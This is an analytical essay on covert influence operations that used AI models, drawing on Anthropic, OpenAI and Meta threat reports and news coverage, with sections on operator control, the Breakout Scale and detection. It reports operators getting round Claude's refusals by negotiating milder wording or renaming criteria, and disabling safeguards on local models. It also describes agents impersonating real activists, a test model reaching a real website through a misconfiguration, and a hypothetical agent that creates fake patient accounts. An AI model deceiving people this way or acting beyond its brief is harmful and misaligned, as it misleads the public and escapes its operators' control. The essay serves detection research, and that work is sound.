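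The operator chose the subject, slant and form of each article and left only the wording to the model. In every request, the operator required the same output format, an exact length and a few links, so that software could publish the result automatically. The model wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others by real journalists to give them the political slant the operator wanted.

The network often slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic believes that LKM worked for whoever was paying, in which case the contradictions were part of the service it sold. Its messages would score badly for coherence, but coherence can only be judged against a goal, and LKM probably had several.

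Anthropic also reports a heavy focus on the Democratic Republic of Congo, with articles that usually took the government's side in its dispute with Rwanda. However, only 318 articles, or 3.6 per cent of the total, were about Congo. The others may have been written for other clients, or as filler to make the sites look like newsrooms. Anthropic could not confirm who paid for the articles about Congo and found no evidence that a government directed them.

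### A dashboard for Malaysia

Another account was used to build a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic found clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse. Its operators also fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

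The platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. The operator could adapt messages to different audiences without delegating much, because it divided up the voters in advance instead of letting each account learn from the people it met. The drawback is that a plan based on these data doesn't reflect what people in a constituency are currently saying.

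A dashboard showed the operator how many views and likes the fake accounts had generated for each target. The operator could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Because the operator could set theViews figure, it revealed nothing about the public. According to the dashboard, the accounts had generated millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify this. A company selling such a service has good reason to show large numbers, as did the human staff who reported to their superiors.

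The operator did not fully control its own model either. Claude refused several requests, including one for a dossier it identified as political defamation, and the operator then negotiated milder wording to get something similar. Park's point that organisations renting a model inherit its vendor's limits evidently applies to covert operators too, although some can get around some of those limits by negotiating.

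### Control through shared files

Some operators kept their instructions in files that an agent read at the start of each session. Anthropic links one such operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its staff worked in separate workspaces on a shared agent platform, but every workspace followed the same playbook. The workspaces' memory files listed approved sources, banned words and other rules, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The agent also held live political conversations while posing as a real activist, apparently without the activist's contacts noticing.

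People still supervised this work. A committee approved content, and corrections went through a formal review. Anthropic considers central direction likely but could not verify its extent.

A second operation, which campaigned against the Muslim Brotherhood, reused one statement of doctrine across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic attributes the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

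Like a commander's intent, these files give every session the same purpose and limits. Anthropic observes that the people producing content did not need to coordinate with or even know one another. This would suit a covert group, but a mistake in the shared file would probably appear in every workspace's output.

An operation can also run with little supervision without adapting to events or its audience. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested batches of content from Claude, each containing 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions, all favouring the Awami League party. The totals of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories imply about 100 batches. A second program scheduled the finished videos a month or more ahead, so they could not reflect the previous day's news or viewers' comments.

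In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who produced daily content for a local radio station used Claude to control staff. The operator had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles against criteria Claude had written, and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude objected that the criteria gave weight to politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

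### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI rate such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further on any of them. In Category Three, it spreads among communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, it reaches mainstream media. In Category Five, celebrities amplify it. Category Six operations provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence.

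| Operation | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Comments and cartoons on US tariffs, probably from China | One | One platform |
| LKM's news sites | Two | The network's own sites and accounts |
| Platform aimed at Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, with no sign of genuine communities |
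| Iranian opposition in exile | Two | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Three | Several channels on three platforms |
| Iranian state institutions | Three | Several platforms, including channels close to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Several social media platforms |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets |

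OpenAI rated the campaign on tariffs, and Anthropic rated the others.

The scale measures where content spread, not how many people saw it or whether they believed it. The radio operation has the highest rating because it broadcast from a transmitter. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, years before the operator used Claude. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content, so the model's contribution was to help staff fill channels that already had an audience.

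Small differences between ratings may mean little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Malaysian platform, which also used several platforms with no visible breakout, in Category Two.

Even a high rating would not establish whether a campaign changed public opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

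Open campaigns also often report their reach but not their effect. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes messages that the company sent to about 130,000 younger users in Pakistan who had connections to terrorist accounts it had removed. The messages explained the connection, warned of the risks and linked to educational material. The report gives no measure of what those users did afterwards.

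### Agents at every stage

In September 2026 Sheera Frenkel, Eli Tan and Dustin Volz of the New York Times described campaigns that delegated much more. According to their article, reprinted in part as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on freely available Chinese models and deployed hundreds of them. Anonymous US officials said the agents handled every stage, from opening fake accounts to coordinating messages. People familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

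These operators had fewer limits on what they could delegate than Claude's users did. In most cases they had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from taking part. They could also run the model on their own hardware, where no vendor can watch or intervene.

The New York Times counted nearly 80,000 followers for the Iranian campaign, whose accounts posed as ordinary Americans and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta reports removing four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it linked to Iran, in what appears to be the same network. It says about 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta says AI generated some of the content but does not mention agents in this case.

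Both versions may be correct. Meta can see how an account behaves, but not always whether a person or a program is operating it, and US intelligence may have had evidence from the operator's side. The officials may also have overstated how much the agents did. The network had followers, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of its offers to collaborate with politicians and news organisations succeeded, the Greek outlet Skai.gr (2026) reports.

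Descriptions of automation can also be misleading. The New York Times quotes Meta as saying that AI has become part of systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but omits the end of Meta's sentence, "per unit of output". LKM's template also required very little work per article, but the operator had decided nearly everything that mattered in advance. The amount of labour per message is therefore weak evidence of who controls a campaign.

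### IntelEye

One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. A US security official told the New York Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts and joined discussions of Israel's coming election. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

The firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different account, which the Jerusalem Post (2026) summarises in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. Sellek said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement and were not very successful. He said the firm "does not operate influence campaigns" and did this as defensive research, to learn how others could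 misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection.

Several explanations fit the posts on both sides. A researcher might want examples of each kind, a contractor might have two clients, and someone trying to inflame the debate might attack and defend the same politician. The agents may also have had no clear instructions about whom to support. Outsiders would need the firm's prompts and contracts to tell these explanations apart. Whatever the purpose, people who read the comments during a real election campaign were exposed to fake accounts.

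It is easy to overestimate a fleet by counting the accounts its operator bought. Only a tenth of the accounts IntelEye bought worked, and even those apparently achieved little.

### Do autonomous swarms exist yet?

In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Whether the New York Times report contradicts them depends largely on what counts as a swarm. Their definition is close to the one in the *Science* article, but it treats each property as a matter of degree and adds the ability to divide tasks among agents. Neither a large volume of AI-written text nor a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule meets this definition.

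By this standard, LKM's network and the Bangladeshi videos were not swarms, however much they published. The Malaysian platform had many coordinated accounts, but people seem to have set the accounts' targets. The Iranian exiles' platform comes closer to being a swarm because it had persistent memory and could work between instructions.

The campaigns reported in the New York Times come closest to autonomous operation, because agents reportedly ran the accounts and coordinated the messages. They would reach the third of Schroeder and colleagues' four levels of autonomy if the agents also changed their approach in response to the public. The officials described the agents' tasks but did not say whether the agents revised the campaign's intermediate goals, as the fourth level requires. Agents could have performed all of those tasks while following a plan that people wrote.

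Meta similarly reports experiments with automation in several networks, but has not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale". This does not rule out a few crude campaigns with hundreds of agents. The evidence therefore supports the existence of agent-run campaigns, but not of large, self-directed swarms.

Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and models supplying volume and translation. Models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, so local people are more valuable for campaigns in those languages. They cite one such mixed campaign, already run with state backing, whose adoption of AI coincided with a larger output of articles. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

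A lack of technical ability probably does not explain why operators keep so much control. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic describes in the same report, some groups of agents broke into systems and stole data for hours or days with minimal supervision, although people still chose most targets and reviewed the results. Influence operators may have more reason to keep people involved, because a program can check at once whether a stolen password works but cannot easily tell whether a reader has changed their mind. Many may also find that a fixed template is cheap and gives their clients what they pay for.

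### Uniformity and the campaigns that nobody catches

LKM's central control helped investigators find it. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Their tone varied by region, but the underlying story was the same.

Such timing is weaker evidence than it looks. If 70 unconnected sites each published one article at a random moment in the day, about ten pairs of articles would appear within three minutes of each other on average. Five articles within a single three-minute window would be far more suspicious, since that would happen on only about one day in 900. But real newsrooms also publish close together when news breaks or when they use the same agency report. Anthropic looked further because of the shared text and timing, and then connected the sites to one account through their shared hosting.

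Other investigators have relied on similar patterns:

- Meta found a group of accounts, in a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, that posted identical messages in very quick succession.
- OpenAI linked two sets of accounts partly because both had quoted the same unrelated post on X within a few hours.
- The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter found more than a hundred AI-run accounts writing comments of the same type against rivals of the party Otzma Yehudit, according to IsraelInfo's Russian-language report (2026) on the party's campaign. FakeReporter attributed them to the party's campaign consultants.

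In most of these cases, the accounts' shared behaviour exposed them. This suggests that an operator's instructions and software can leave more evidence than the model's style does, although using copies of one model may add to that evidence.

This also makes the known campaigns a biased sample. Suppose 50 campaigns are uniform and 50 are varied, and investigators find 60 per cent of the uniform ones but only 10 per cent of the varied ones. They would know of 30 uniform campaigns and five varied ones, and might conclude that 86 per cent of all campaigns are uniform. Nobody knows the real detection rates. We therefore cannot infer from LKM and similar cases that most operators choose tight control, or that those who delegate more usually fail.

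Meta found the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and concludes that behavioural detection still works. Because the report covers only networks that Meta found, it cannot show how many Meta missed. One of Meta's Russian cases began with information from OpenAI, and Anthropic found two of its nine operations after tips from other organisations. Even a company with good access to the evidence evidently misses some campaigns when it works alone.

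Model vendors also miss operators who run open models on their own machines. OpenAI noted in June that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models. If such operators delegate more to their agents, the vendors' reports will make influence operations look more centrally controlled than they are.

The sample may be biased toward failure too. Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the network could build a genuine audience, so a longer campaign might have done better. However, Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so LKM had at least eleven weeks to find readers after the articles of 11 September. Its low engagement is therefore some evidence that the campaign itself was weak.

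Operators also change their tactics in response to removals. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign on its platforms, have added several smaller and more varied campaigns to their original high-volume operation. If others do the same, the campaigns in the next set of disclosures may look less uniform even if operators have just as much control over them.

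### When an agent goes beyond its brief

These campaigns include no clear case of an agent abandoning its operator's goal, perhaps because outsiders rarely know the goal well enough to notice. Meta discloses a different loss of control during a pre-release cybersecurity test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. A misconfiguration in another company's test environment let the model interact with a real website. Meta says it has dealt with the problem. The case shows that an operator can be wrong about where its agent is acting. It does not show that the model disregarded its instructions, because the mistake was in the environment.

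An agent could also pursue its goal by means the operator never intended. Suppose one of the health agency's agents opened several accounts and posted from them as satisfied patients. Every post might support vaccination and contain correct medical facts, so staff who read only the posts could miss the deception. The agency could give its agents no means of opening accounts, which would be more reliable than telling them not to. It would still have to test that barrier, since Meta's accident began with a barrier that did not work.
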